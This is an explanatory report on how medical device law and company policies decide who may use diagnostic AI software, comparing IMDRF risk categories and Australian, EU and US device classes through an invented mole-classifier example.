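# Who may use diagnostic AI: clinician-only access, supervised patient use and risk tiers

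## How a medical AI tool comes to have a permitted user

Medical AI tools are programs that use machine learning to help detect, diagnose, monitor or treat disease. Some run inside hospitals and send their results to a radiologist or cardiologist, while others run on a patient's phone. Who may use a tool depends mostly on medical device law, which also covers pacemakers and blood-pressure monitors. It also depends on the laws that license doctors and nurses, and on the conditions a company sets for its customers.

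Regulators call a program that is itself a medical device *software as a medical device*. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2013), a voluntary group of national regulators, defined it as software that has a medical purpose and achieves it without being part of a hardware device. *How the TGA regulates software-based medical devices* (2021), draft guidance from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), gives the example of a program that diagnoses a disease from a questionnaire. It excludes the software embedded in a pacemaker because the TGA regulates that software as a component of the pacemaker.

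The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, including software built into hardware, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

### Intended use

A program is a medical device because of its purpose more than its technology. The US statute covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", among other medical purposes, as quoted in the FDA's order on skin-cancer aids, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026). *Intended use* is what the maker says the product is for, which patients it is for and who should use it, and most regulatory duties follow from it. The TGA compares two apps that both measure and display heart rate, one offered for fitness and the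 other for detecting an abnormally slow or fast heartbeat. The second purpose brings that app under device law even if the two work in much the same way.

A disclaimer alone does not determine who a tool is intended for. The eCFR's *Part 801—Labeling* (2026), from the online text of the US federal regulations, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. The FDA may infer that intent from advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the way the company distributes it. If a company knowingly offers a product for a purpose missing from its label, that purpose can become an intended use. The rule makes one exception, which is that a company does not acquire a new intended use solely because it knows that health care providers are using its authorised device in an unapproved way. It makes no matching exception for a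 company that knows patients are using its clinicians' tool.

A device's intended use covers who will use it as well as the disease it addresses. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists intended users among the elements of a good intended-use statement, along with the medical purpose, the condition, the patient population and the place of use. It distinguishes lay users, licensed professionals who are not physicians, general practitioners and specialists. It also states, "Two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are distinct devices". Permission to sell a program to specialists therefore does not cover selling it to the public, because in regulatory terms the public version is a different product that has not yet been reviewed.

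### One algorithm, several devices

The mole classifier, an invented example, is a program that assesses from a photograph whether a mole may be melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill. Its maker wants to offer the same program to dermatologists, to a clinic's patients under supervision, and to anyone with a phone.

The FDA order of March 2026 is close to this case. It eased the review of two kinds of skin-lesion analyser and included the user in the official name of the new device type, which ends "by physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer". These devices are *adjunctive*, meaning that they add information to the doctor's own examination of a lesion the doctor already finds suspicious. Some commenters asked the agency to let general practitioners use them as well. The FDA refused, saying that "different users present different risks". It reasoned that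 choosing which lesions to test requires a trained clinician, and that the studies supporting the devices used lesions chosen that way.

In January 2024, the FDA created a separate device type for physicians without that training. The first such device was DermaSensor, a handheld instrument that shines light on a skin lesion and analyses the light that returns. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024), describes a tool that helps a primary care doctor decide whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist. The technical descriptions of the two device types match almost word for word. In both, a software algorithm analyses optical or other physical properties of a skin lesion and returns a classification. The types differ chiefly in which doctor uses the device and what decision that doctor has to make. Neither type is open to the general public.

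### Sensitivity, specificity and triage

The user matters partly because of arithmetic. A tool's *sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy cases it clears. Suppose the mole classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and is used on two groups of moles that each contain ten melanomas.

| | Moles a dermatologist already suspects | Moles photographed by the public |
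|---|---|---|
| Moles tested | 100 | 10,000 |
| Melanomas among them | 10 | 10 |
| Melanomas flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Melanomas missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 27 | 2,997 |
| Share of flagged moles that are melanoma | 1 in 4 | about 1 in 334 |

The program is equally accurate in both columns, but the chance that a warning is correct differs considerably between them. A missed melanoma is also riskier for someone using the program alone, who may accept the all-clear and wait, whereas a dermatologist who finds the mole suspicious can remove it whatever the result. Real figures would probably differ more, because people at home take worse photographs and photograph lesions that no study included.

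An acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after the result. In DermaSensor's main study, which covered 1,579 lesions, the device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%, so it flagged roughly four out of five harmless lesions. According to the decision summary on Innolitics, a nearly identical specificity in earlier data was acceptable because the benefit of finding a skin cancer outweighs the harm of an unnecessary referral. This argument holds when a doctor has already picked out the lesion and a false alarm leads to one appointment with a dermatologist. It is much weaker for an app with millions of users.

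In July 2022, advisers to the FDA recommended judging accuracy separately for dermatologists, primary care doctors and lay users. They wanted higher thresholds for a tool used on its own than for one that supplements a doctor. The FDA's 2026 order requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions likely to spread, or a clinical justification for a lower figure. The maker must also show that doctors characterise lesions more accurately with the device than without it. This second requirement tests the software and its user together, so the result is weak evidence about any other combination of software and user.

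*Triage* means sorting cases by urgency. The mole classifier would be performing triage if it told people to see a dermatologist this week, to mention the mole at their next check-up or to do nothing. *Under-triage* is advising less urgent care than the case needs, such as telling someone with a melanoma to wait until next year's check-up. *Over-triage* is the opposite error, such as sending someone with a freckle to an emergency department. Triage is also a separate intended use. The FDA left triage and general screening out of the 2026 order and wrote that it would need more data to address either, so even a dermatologist's device may not carry a triage claim.

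### Three kinds of access

The three ways of offering the mole classifier correspond to three kinds of access. Under *clinician-only access*, the output is meant to reach only health professionals, who decide what to do with it. For example, a dermatologist photographs a mole, reads the result and decides whether to take a biopsy. Under *supervised patient use*, the patient uses the tool directly while a named clinician sets its limits, reviews its output or both. A clinic might give a patient the app after a skin examination, tell him which moles to photograph each month and have his dermatologist check every result. Under *unsupervised patient use*, the patient gets the output and acts on it with no clinician responsible for that use, as when someone downloads the app, photographs a mole and reads that the risk is low.

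These are working terms for patterns that recur in several laws and in company policy, not the categories of any one statute. Some products fit more than one. For example, the TGA describes software that tracks a patient's recovery from shingles using uploaded photographs of the rash. Both health professionals and consumers can use it, with or without a professional's oversight.

The terms also do not correspond neatly to words that regulators already use. IMDRF calls an output "supervised" if it affects care without anyone approving it, while a user watches and can intervene. The word describes how independently the machine acts, regardless of who is using it. A "prescription" device can fall under either clinician-only access or supervised patient use. *Prescription devices* (2024), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows a licensed practitioner to deliver such a device to its final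 user, or to order it for that person, with the practitioner's name and any directions on the label.

### Four ways to restrict the user

A *risk class* is the legal tier that sets how much review a device needs. US law has three: class I for low risk, class II for moderate and class III for high. Many regulators draw on an IMDRF grid that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's output. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces this grid. A class does not usually forbid anyone to use a product, but a higher class requires more evidence, and a maker may decide that a lay version is not worth the cost of the studies. In Australia, the class can also depend directly on the user, because the TGA places diagnostic software one class higher when it informs an individual than when it informs a relevant health professional.

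The split between *prescription* and *over-the-counter* devices restricts users more openly. US law requires a device to carry adequate directions for use, which the eCFR defines as "directions under which the layman can use a device safely" and for its intended purpose. If such directions are possible, the device can be sold over the counter, without a practitioner's order, provided it meets the other requirements for its class. Such directions cannot be written for a device that is unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision, whether because of its potential for harm, how it works or the other measures its use requires. Section 801.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations exempts the maker of such a device from providing them, but the maker may sell it only to practitioners or on their order, and the label must carry the words "Rx only" or an equivalent warning.

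So prescription status is legally an exemption from a labelling duty. In practice, whether the mole classifier needs that exemption depends on whether any instructions would let an untrained person choose the right moles, photograph them properly and understand what a negative result does not rule out.

A *legal exclusion* can take a tool out of device law entirely if its users are professionals. In the US, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress excluded certain software that gives health care professionals recommendations whose basis they can independently review.

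Companies set their own *account checks and terms of use*, which vary in strictness. OpenAI offers a separate version of its chatbot ChatGPT to US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Applicants must supply a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a US health care provider, and an outside firm verifies their licence, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The check restricts access to this version and its clinical search and documentation tools. Clinicians keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and patients can still get medical answers from ordinary ChatGPT because it is open to the public.

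OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers questions from the medical literature, has a login that is stricter than its terms of use. Its *Network Terms of Use* (2025) describe the service as intended for physicians and other health professionals, and reserve the company's right to check what users declare about their profession. They also warn consumers who use the service anyway not to treat the information as medical advice. According to the Mayo Clinic Library's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*, nobody can search without an account, and a free personal account requires a provider number.

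### Device law and licensing law

Device law determines what a company may sell, what evidence it needs and what label the product must carry, while licensing law determines who may diagnose and treat others. The label of a prescription device depends on both. The federal warning in the Code of Federal Regulations restricts sale to the order of a practitioner and leaves a blank for the type, which can be "physician", "dentist" or any other practitioner whom state law licenses to use or order the device. Federal law therefore requires a licensed person but leaves state law to determine who qualifies, so a nurse practitioner may be able to order a device in one state and not in another.

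Device law also regulates makers more strictly than doctors. If a general practitioner uses a device that the FDA classified for dermatologists, the maker's knowledge of this does not by itself give the device a new intended use. It is then mainly up to licensing boards and malpractice courts to judge whether the doctor acted properly. OpenEvidence divides responsibility similarly in its contract, which makes users solely responsible for obeying the laws on medical practice and states that the company is not a health care provider.

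Licensing law generally does not cover a patient who checks her own mole, since she is treating nobody else, which leaves the software to regulate. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people have proposed regulating generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, more like a health care provider than a device. Under that approach, a tool would presumably have to prove its competence much as a doctor does, and the limits on its use would resemble a licence to practise more than a product label.

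## The international grid of severity, output and user

Many regulators draw on the grid in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (document N12, 2014). According to the National Law Review (2014), an FDA official led the working group that wrote the document. The other members were regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, industry groups and some companies.

N12 has four *risk categories*, from I (lowest impact on patients or public health) to IV (highest). The categories are not legal risk classes. The IMDRF wrote that they do not by themselves imply any regulatory controls, and that aligning them with existing classification rules would take further work.

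The first draft was more ambitious than the final version. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014), a March presentation of that draft, recommended outside checks for every category, but independent review of clinical effectiveness only for the most dangerous one. A two-month consultation then drew more than 700 comments. Bakul Patel, the group's chair, reported in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014) that the final version would replace the recommended controls with general considerations for manufacturers. The group also reversed the numbering, so category I in the March draft corresponds to category IV today.

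### Severity and output

The grid's rows describe the patient's situation. A situation is *critical* when accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health, or to limit a threat to public health. The disease is typically life-threatening and needs major treatment, and time may be short. The patients may be fragile, as children often are. The IMDRF's examples include software that reads brain images after a stroke, when doctors must quickly tell a blocked blood vessel from a bleed to choose a treatment.

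A situation is *serious* when accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or when timely treatment is important to limit irreversible long-term harm. The disease progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable without major treatment. A short delay would not normally kill or disable the patient. In a *non-serious* situation, accuracy is important but not critical for preventing irreversible harm. The disease progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. Examples include migraine and astigmatism.

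The columns describe how much the output matters to the decision. Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone will use its output, immediately or soon, to give therapy or detect a disease. It *drives clinical management* if it guides the next test or treatment by aiding a diagnosis or treatment, sorting patients by urgency or picking up early signs of disease. It *informs clinical management* if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering any near-term action.

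| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives management | Output informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical situation | IV | III | II |
| Serious situation | III | II | I |
| Non-serious situation | II | I | I |

The manufacturer finds the right cell by writing a definition statement that sets out the software's purpose, the situation it is for and its core functions. If the statement covers situations of differing severity, the software takes the highest category that applies. The IMDRF applied this rule to a program that recommends diagnoses for kidney function, heart risk and anaemia, and placed it in category II because some of these conditions are serious, though others may not be.

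N12 lists sixteen aspects of software and its use that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including how much the user relies on the output, how well the user can spot an error and how strong the clinical evidence is. The IMDRF judged that a statement of intended use would identify only some of them, and it grouped those into the two axes. The others do not affect the category, so a thoroughly tested program and an untested one with the same intended use fall in the same cell. The 2026 proposals on access would change this, among other things.

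### The lay-user note

The grid has no axis for the type of user, which is covered in the row descriptions. Section 5.2 of N12 lists software "intended for specialized trained users" among the features of a critical situation. The serious and non-serious rows allow for either trained users or lay users (people without relevant clinical training, such as patients and carers).

A note under the serious row makes an exception. If lay users are to use software as a medical device (SaMD) in a serious situation "without the support from specialized professionals", it "should be considered as SaMD used in a 'critical situation or condition'". The table below applies the note to each cell for lay users without that support.

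| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives management | Output informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical situation | IV | III | II |
| Serious situation | III → IV | II → III | I → II |
| Non-serious situation | II | I | I |

Three cells change, each by one category. The serious row becomes identical to the critical row, so the grid has two levels of severity for these users instead of three.

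Whether a condition is classed as serious therefore matters much more for a patient's tool than for a doctor's. When software drives management, reclassifying the condition from non-serious to serious raises the category from I to II if a doctor uses it, but from I to III if a patient uses it alone. In the first column, the same change raises the patient's tool from II to IV. Makers of consumer apps thus have a strong incentive to describe the condition their app addresses as non-serious.

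The critical row describes software for trained users, so it is less clear whether lay people may still use a lay tool placed there. If trained use is a requirement, the note that moves lay tools into this row amounts to a ban. If it is only a typical feature, lay use remains possible. The IMDRF's worked examples favour the second reading. They place a program that diagnoses skin lesions in the critical row because of the disease alone, without mentioning who uses it or whether the patients are fragile. A ban would also be out of place in a document whose categories imply no regulatory controls. N12 probably treats unsupported lay use as a reason for more caution and lets regulators decide whether to forbid it.

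The note also does not define "support", which could mean that a doctor reviews every result, prescribes an app once and never looks at it again, or answers the phone if a patient calls. It is unclear whether a general practitioner counts as a "specialized" professional for skin cancer. These definitions determine whether a patient's tool in a serious situation moves up a category.

### Why severity and user go together

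The IMDRF does not explain the note, but its descriptions of the three situations contain most of the argument. In a critical situation, urgency "could affect the user's ability to reflect on the output information". In a serious one, the user normally has more time and so a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. The IMDRF also warns that users without enough skill may not question inaccurate output. The risk is greater still for fragile patients, presumably because they are less able to recover from a wrong or late decision.

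The reasoning seems to be that many software errors do harm only if nobody catches them, and that catching one takes time and knowledge. On this reasoning, a serious situation ranks below a critical one partly because the user has time to catch errors. A patient using the software alone has the time but usually lacks the knowledge, so this reason for the lower ranking no longer holds.

This argument depends on trained users catching errors. The IMDRF acknowledged in 2014 that users who become accustomed to software may stop questioning it. Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, lists *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine over one's own knowledge, among the risks of medical AI. The draft also includes patients and lay users among the people whose oversight is essential, so the IMDRF does not assume that only clinicians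 can notice a mistake. It suggests designing devices with the user's ability to interpret and override the output in mind.

The argument also leaves out what the patient would do without the tool. A person who has a stroke at home may have no trained user nearby, and a fallible app could be better than nothing. N12 includes the output's benefit over current practice among its sixteen aspects but does not use it to set the category.

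The link between user and severity is older than the grid. N12's appendix traces its principles to the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), whose work the IMDRF continued. It lists user skills among the factors the two frameworks share. GHTF's *Principles of IVD Medical Devices Classification* (2008) covers *in vitro diagnostics*, tests on samples such as blood or urine. It has four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and normally puts home tests in class C. A home test drops to class B if its result does not determine a medically critical status, or if the result is preliminary and a laboratory test has to follow. Home blood glucose tests are therefore in class C, and home pregnancy tests are in class B.

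The GHTF's stated reason was that people with no technical expertise generally use these tests, so the labelling and instructions are critical to a proper outcome. This concern is narrower than the one in N12. People can learn to place a drop of blood on a strip from a clear leaflet, but not easily how to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

The IMDRF later revised these rules in *Principles of In Vitro Diagnostic (IVD) Medical Devices Classification* (2021), which uses N12's definition of a critical situation to decide whether a lay user's device belongs in class C. The revision also drops the 2008 exception for preliminary results that need laboratory follow-up, so a professional check after a home test can no longer lower the test's class. Under N12's note, however, professional support still keeps a serious situation from counting as critical.

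### The mole classifier in the grid

Two of the IMDRF's examples are close to the mole classifier. Software that diagnoses whether a lesion is malignant is in category IV. Software that photographs a lesion or tracks its growth to supplement the other information a health care provider uses is in category III. Both are in the critical row, because skin cancer may be life-threatening and need prompt treatment. The IMDRF's March presentation had also used skin cancer diagnosis as its example of very high impact.

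The classifier arguably belongs in the serious row instead, because that row's definition mentions avoiding an unnecessary biopsy, which a dermatologist may want from the classifier. The table gives the category for both placements.

| User and output | If the situation is critical | If the situation is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist, who adds the result to an examination | III | II |
| Patient, whose dermatologist checks every result | III | II |
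| Anyone with a phone, told how soon to see a doctor | III | III |
| Anyone with a phone, told whether the mole is malignant | IV | IV |

The lay-user note affects only the last column, where it raises the third row from II to III and the fourth from III to IV. The IMDRF already considers skin cancer a critical situation, so the note has no effect there, and the dermatologist's tool and the public triage app share category III. Yet the earlier calculation showed that a warning is far more likely to be correct for the dermatologist than for the public. The grid does not reflect that difference because neither axis measures how common the disease is among the people tested.

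Who the user is can still affect the category by changing which column applies. A dermatologist would treat the words "likely melanoma" as one piece of evidence, while someone at home might have no other evidence. The IMDRF's March draft accounted for this by reserving the first column for information that was the primary or only basis for a decision. The final definitions depend more on the maker's stated purpose. A company could describe its public app as advice on when to see a doctor and stay in category III, even if most users read "no need for an appointment" as a diagnosis.

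### Symptoms of unknown severity

Chest pain may come from a strained muscle or a heart attack, and the person who has it often cannot tell which. Suppose an app asks about the pain and advises the user to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait. The grid classifies the product, not the individual episode. Because the app's purpose covers both trivial and life-threatening causes, N12's highest-category rule puts it in the critical row, even if most of its users have something minor.

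The column is harder to settle. N12 lists triage under driving clinical management, which would make the app category III. But the advice to "call an ambulance" also prompts immediate action, a characteristic of software that treats or diagnoses, which would make the app category IV.

The maker might try to avoid the critical row by excluding heart problems and offering the app only for indigestion. But a heart attack can feel like indigestion, so the exclusion would protect only users who could already tell the two apart. The app would get a lower category, but some of the same people would still use it for the same pain.

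The severity of many complaints is also unknown until someone diagnoses them. The IMDRF put skin lesions in the critical row because the disease "may be life threatening", although many lesions are harmless. If applied consistently, this standard would put many other symptoms in that row. A headache is usually harmless but may be a sign of bleeding in the brain, and N12 gives no threshold for how likely the dangerous cause has to be. It does place a migraine risk score for healthy people in category I, but that program starts from a named condition. The rows work best for software that manages a known disease, rather than software that has to find out what is wrong and therefore how severe it is.

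Even when the disease is known, its row in the grid can understate the danger of a software error, because the row reflects the urgency of the disease. One of the IMDRF's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. It is in category II because it aids the treatment of a condition that is not normally time-critical, but an insulin overdose can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours.

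It is also unclear how the lay-user note applies to the insulin calculator. If patients use the calculator without professional support, the note raises it to category III. A phone app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper is in category III, as treatment in a serious situation. The note would raise it to IV for someone using it alone. The IMDRF mentions neither the note nor professional support in these examples. The working group may have assumed that a doctor was involved, or it may not have checked its examples against the note.

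### What N81 adds

The IMDRF's 2025 document on characterising medical device software, N81, supplements N12 and does not replace it. EFPIA (2024), a trade association for the European pharmaceutical industry, commented on the draft that some people had taken N81 as a replacement for N12 and its "four-box classification". EFPIA proposed a sentence to correct that impression, and the final document contains it.

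N12 distinguishes only trained users from lay users, while N81 has the four types described earlier. The IMDRF counts community workers and health volunteers as lay users if they have no medical qualifications, and groups nurse practitioners with general practitioners. It also suggests that manufacturers ask whether the software lets new kinds of users perform a clinical task, whether users need expertise, or access to it, to understand the output, and whether access to the output depends on the user's credentials. The answers do not add up to a score, and no single answer changes a product's category.

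An example in N81 compares two versions of a program that displays trends from a wearable monitor for people with heart failure. In one version only the patient sees the data, and in the other the patient's health care provider sees it too. The second version may be less hazardous, because the provider is trained to interpret the trends and the patient does not have to decide alone when to report them. But it also has to present information in ways that suit both patients and providers. The IMDRF concluded that adding a clinician does not always reduce the hazards.

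Another of the IMDRF's examples, a program that searches health records for people with prediabetes, shows the reason more clearly. A clinician reviews everyone the program flags but is not told about anyone below its threshold. The clinician can therefore correct false alarms but may not notice missed cases. The mole classifier would have the same weakness if a clinic's dermatologist checked only the photographs it marked as suspicious.

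N81 also changes how a manufacturer might estimate risk. The probability of harm from a software error can be written as a product:

P(harm) = P(software fails) × P(harm, given that it fails)

The IMDRF notes that experts have no broadly accepted method for estimating the first term, the probability that the software will fail. It suggests setting that term to 1 and estimating the rest from other factors where possible. The rest depends heavily on who receives the wrong output. As an invented example, suppose the mole classifier wrongly clears a melanoma. If a dermatologist would still remove it 80% of the time, and a person at home would seek care 5% of the time, the chance that the melanoma goes untreated is 20% in the clinic and 95% at home. Raising the program's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would change neither figure, because both assume that the program has already missed the melanoma.

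The IMDRF advises manufacturers to categorise software before they add *risk controls*, the measures that make a product safer. For supervised patient use, this means that a dermatologist's review counts towards the mole classifier's category if it is part of the intended use, but apparently not if the maker adds it later as a safeguard for a public app. Two products with the same doctor reading the same results could therefore fall into different categories because their makers described them differently.

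N81 leaves the legal decision to each country. The IMDRF declined to prescribe a single correct category for any device, because national authorities have different philosophies and legal duties. It added that authorities in different places may reasonably disagree about how a particular group of users will take in information. A regulator can therefore follow N81 and still decide how much difference a lay user makes.

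In September 2026, regulators reported how far they had adopted the forum's documents (IMDRF, 2026). Those in Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland reported following N12 in full. Those in Argentina, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States reported following it in part. The US, Canadian, Japanese and South Korean regulators reported full adoption of N81. The regulators assessed their own adoption of each document as a whole, so their reports do not show which countries apply the lay-user note.

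## How national device classes treat software used by patients

National device laws differ in how much weight they give to a lay user. Australia's rule for diagnostic software depends partly on who makes the diagnosis, while the European Union's main rule for software does not mention the user. In the United States, the FDA decides separately for each type of device.

### Australia: who makes the diagnosis

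Australia has four classes for software devices, which are I, IIa, IIb and III in order of increasing risk. Its Rule 4.5 covers software that diagnoses or screens for a disease. According to the TGA's *Classification of active medical devices (including software-based medical devices)* (2021), the class depends on how serious the disease is and who makes the final decision. Software that provides the diagnosis or screening result is put in a higher class, for a disease of the same seriousness, than software that gives information to a "relevant health professional" who then makes the diagnosis. The table lists the classes for both kinds of software, with the TGA's examples.

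| Disease or condition | Software gives the result | Software informs a relevant health professional |
|---|---|---|
| May cause death or severe deterioration without urgent treatment, or poses a high public health risk | III (consumer app that screens a mole for melanoma) | IIb (app that analyses mammograms to help diagnose breast cancer) |
| Otherwise serious, or may pose a moderate public health risk | IIb (app that screens a photographed rash for measles) | IIa (program that helps a general practitioner diagnose diabetes) |
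| Any other | IIa | I |

The difference is one class in every row. The IMDRF's lay-user note, by comparison, affects only serious situations.

The rule classifies diagnostic software by whether the software or a relevant health professional makes the diagnosis, not by who uses it. A patient's diagnostic tool always falls in the higher set of classes, because no such professional assesses the output before the decision is made. A doctor's tool can fall in either set. The TGA puts software that diagnoses emphysema from CT scans in class IIb, the same class as the measles app, because the software makes the diagnosis even if a doctor receives it.

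A relevant health professional needs expertise in the disease concerned, not just a medical licence. The TGA gives the example of certain cancers, which it does not list, for which an oncologist would qualify but a general practitioner would not. A general practitioner could still qualify for other diseases. A company that sold the mole classifier to general practitioners would therefore have to show that these doctors have the expertise to diagnose melanoma, or accept class III.

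The definition of "serious" also depends on patients' abilities. A condition is serious if people generally accept that nobody should diagnose or treat it without consulting a registered health worker. It is also serious if the average person could not evaluate it accurately, or treat it safely, without supervision. The lowest row is therefore mostly for conditions that people can handle themselves. The TGA also does not regulate consumer apps for managing an existing condition that is not serious, provided they suggest no specific treatment.

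The same program can fall under either set of classes, so the regulator needs some sign of which use the maker intends. The TGA's *Regulatory changes for software based medical devices* (2024) puts software that analyses skin photographs for melanoma in class IIb when its instructions name relevant health professionals as the users and the maker sells it only to specialist facilities. It puts a contrasting example in class III because anyone may buy the software, though that example analyses heart scans rather than skin photographs.

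A similar split applies to software that recommends treatment. A program that suggests bypass surgery to a heart surgeon, who then decides, is in class IIb. One that specifies the operation is in class III, even if a surgeon reads the output. A program that recommends the surgery to a layperson is also in class III.

The class of monitoring software, by contrast, depends on how much danger the information could reveal, whoever receives it, and the highest possible class is IIb. The maker of a public mole app probably couldn't get a lower class by saying that the app "monitors" moles, because the TGA applies the highest class that any relevant rule produces. The TGA defines screening as looking for signs of disease in healthy people at risk to see whether they need a diagnostic test, which also covers an app that only tells people whether to see a dermatologist.

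The rules took effect on 25 February 2021 for new applications. Companies with products already on the Australian register had until 1 November 2024 to apply under a higher class if they had notified the TGA, in most cases by 25 August 2021. A company that missed either deadline had to stop supplying the product.

### The European Union: what a wrong decision could cause

The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses the same four class names. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is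 in class I.

None of these conditions refers to the user. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, publishes guidance on the rule that is not legally binding. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) recognises that software may be for professionals or laypeople. Manufacturers of software for laypeople must meet additional safety and performance requirements, but the class stays the same. The MDCG published a revision in June 2025. Sobande (2025), writing for the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, described it as containing useful clarifications but no substantive changes.

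Two fertility examples in a May 2025 draft of that revision, the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), show that lay use has little effect on a device's class. An app that calculates a woman's fertile days to help her conceive is in class I, while software for contraception is in class IIb under a separate rule. The classes differ because of the software's purpose, even though the same woman could use both on her own and enter the same temperatures and dates.

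The draft also contains a table that matches the IMDRF's grid to EU classes. Category IV corresponds to class III and category III to class IIb, while categories I and II both correspond to class IIa. The MDCG offers the table only as an illustration, and it has no separate entry for lay users. Set beside the Australian ladders, it nevertheless gives almost the same classes:

| Severity | Australia: software gives the result | EU: output treats or diagnoses | Australia: software informs a relevant professional | EU: output drives management |
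|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | III | III | IIb | IIb |
| Middle | IIb | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Lowest | IIa | IIa | I | IIa |

The two systems define severity levels differently, so the rows match only roughly, but the classes differ in just one cell, the lowest one for software that leaves the decision to someone else. The main difference is how a product qualifies for the lower-class columns. In Australia, a relevant health professional has to make the diagnosis. In the EU table, the output has to guide the next step without being a diagnosis, and a consumer app can meet that condition. The maker of an app that tells people to see a dermatologist within a week could claim class IIb in the EU, while the same app would be class III in Australia.

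In the EU, software can still fall into a lower class if a clinician takes over a decision from it. The MDCG's draft describes a cognitive therapy program that assesses a patient's depression and adjusts the treatment on its own, which puts it in class III under a rule for self-adjusting devices. If a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing the program's output, the software is in class IIa. This two-class difference is larger than any on the Australian scales, but it depends on how independently the software acts. The patient may use the program directly in both versions.

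There are two arguments for counting lay use under Rule 11 as well. First, the MDCG reads the higher classes as covering harm that is "reasonably likely" if the software's information is wrong. A wrong all-clear is more likely to end in death if no dermatologist has examined the mole, so a reviewer could accept class IIb for the dermatologist's version and insist on class III for the public one. Second, the MDCG's table cites the section of the IMDRF document that contains the lay-user note, which a regulator could treat as adopting the note. The guidance does not explicitly support either argument, and a manufacturer could reply that the drafters would have mentioned the user if they had meant the user to affect the class.

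### Proposed changes to the EU rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the device regulations, including Rule 11. Lawyers disagree about how much would change for software. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the proposal would widen the lower classes, and devices that moved down to the lowest one would no longer need an outside assessment. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the changes as modest, with almost all medical device software likely to remain in class IIa or above. If that is right, most diagnostic apps for patients would still need an outside assessment.

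The proposal would also change how the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties, including risk management, checks on training data and provision for human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Hauglid and Mahler's *Doctor Chatbot* (2023), written when the Act was still a draft, explained that a medical AI system counts as high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it. Its device class therefore determines its duties under both laws. Hauglid and Mahler warned that therapy chatbots might fall into the lowest device class and so escape the AI Act's main requirements, although patients would use them directly and a bad answer to someone at risk of suicide could be fatal.

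The Commission's proposal would take medical devices out of the Act's high-risk scope, according to the trade publication Medical Device Network. Device law would then be the main product-safety check on a patient's diagnostic app, so the app's device class would matter even more. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed the proposal as under way in March 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026), expected adoption by that summer. Rule 11 applies as written until an amendment takes effect.

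### The United States: one type of device at a time

US law has no general rule that puts software in a higher class because laypeople use it. A new kind of device automatically starts in class III and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already in a lower class. Equivalence requires the same intended use, so a version for laypeople cannot normally rely on the clearance of a professional version.

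The FDA's skin-cancer order of March 2026 shows how a restriction on users can help justify a lower class. The order moved two kinds of skin-lesion analyser from class III to class II. Most of the FDA's outside advisers thought the agency needed more information about how the devices perform in real use, and several opposed the move altogether. The FDA replied that it had enough information, "particularly as the intended use of the devices is limited to adjunctive use", and that standalone use would present greater risks. The order also requires the label to state that the user should be a physician trained in skin cancer.

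Commenters worried that the public might read the decision as approval of phone apps. The FDA responded that such apps carry different risks and fall outside the order. At the time, it had not authorised any phone or web app that gives laypeople diagnostic information about skin lesions.

### The mole classifier in the three systems

| Version of the mole classifier | Australia | European Union | United States |
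|---|---|---|---|
| A dermatologist adds the result to an examination | IIb | IIb or III | II, prescription only |
| A patient sees the result and a dermatologist checks it | Probably III | IIb or III | III by default |
| Anyone with a phone learns whether a mole looks malignant | III | III | III by default |

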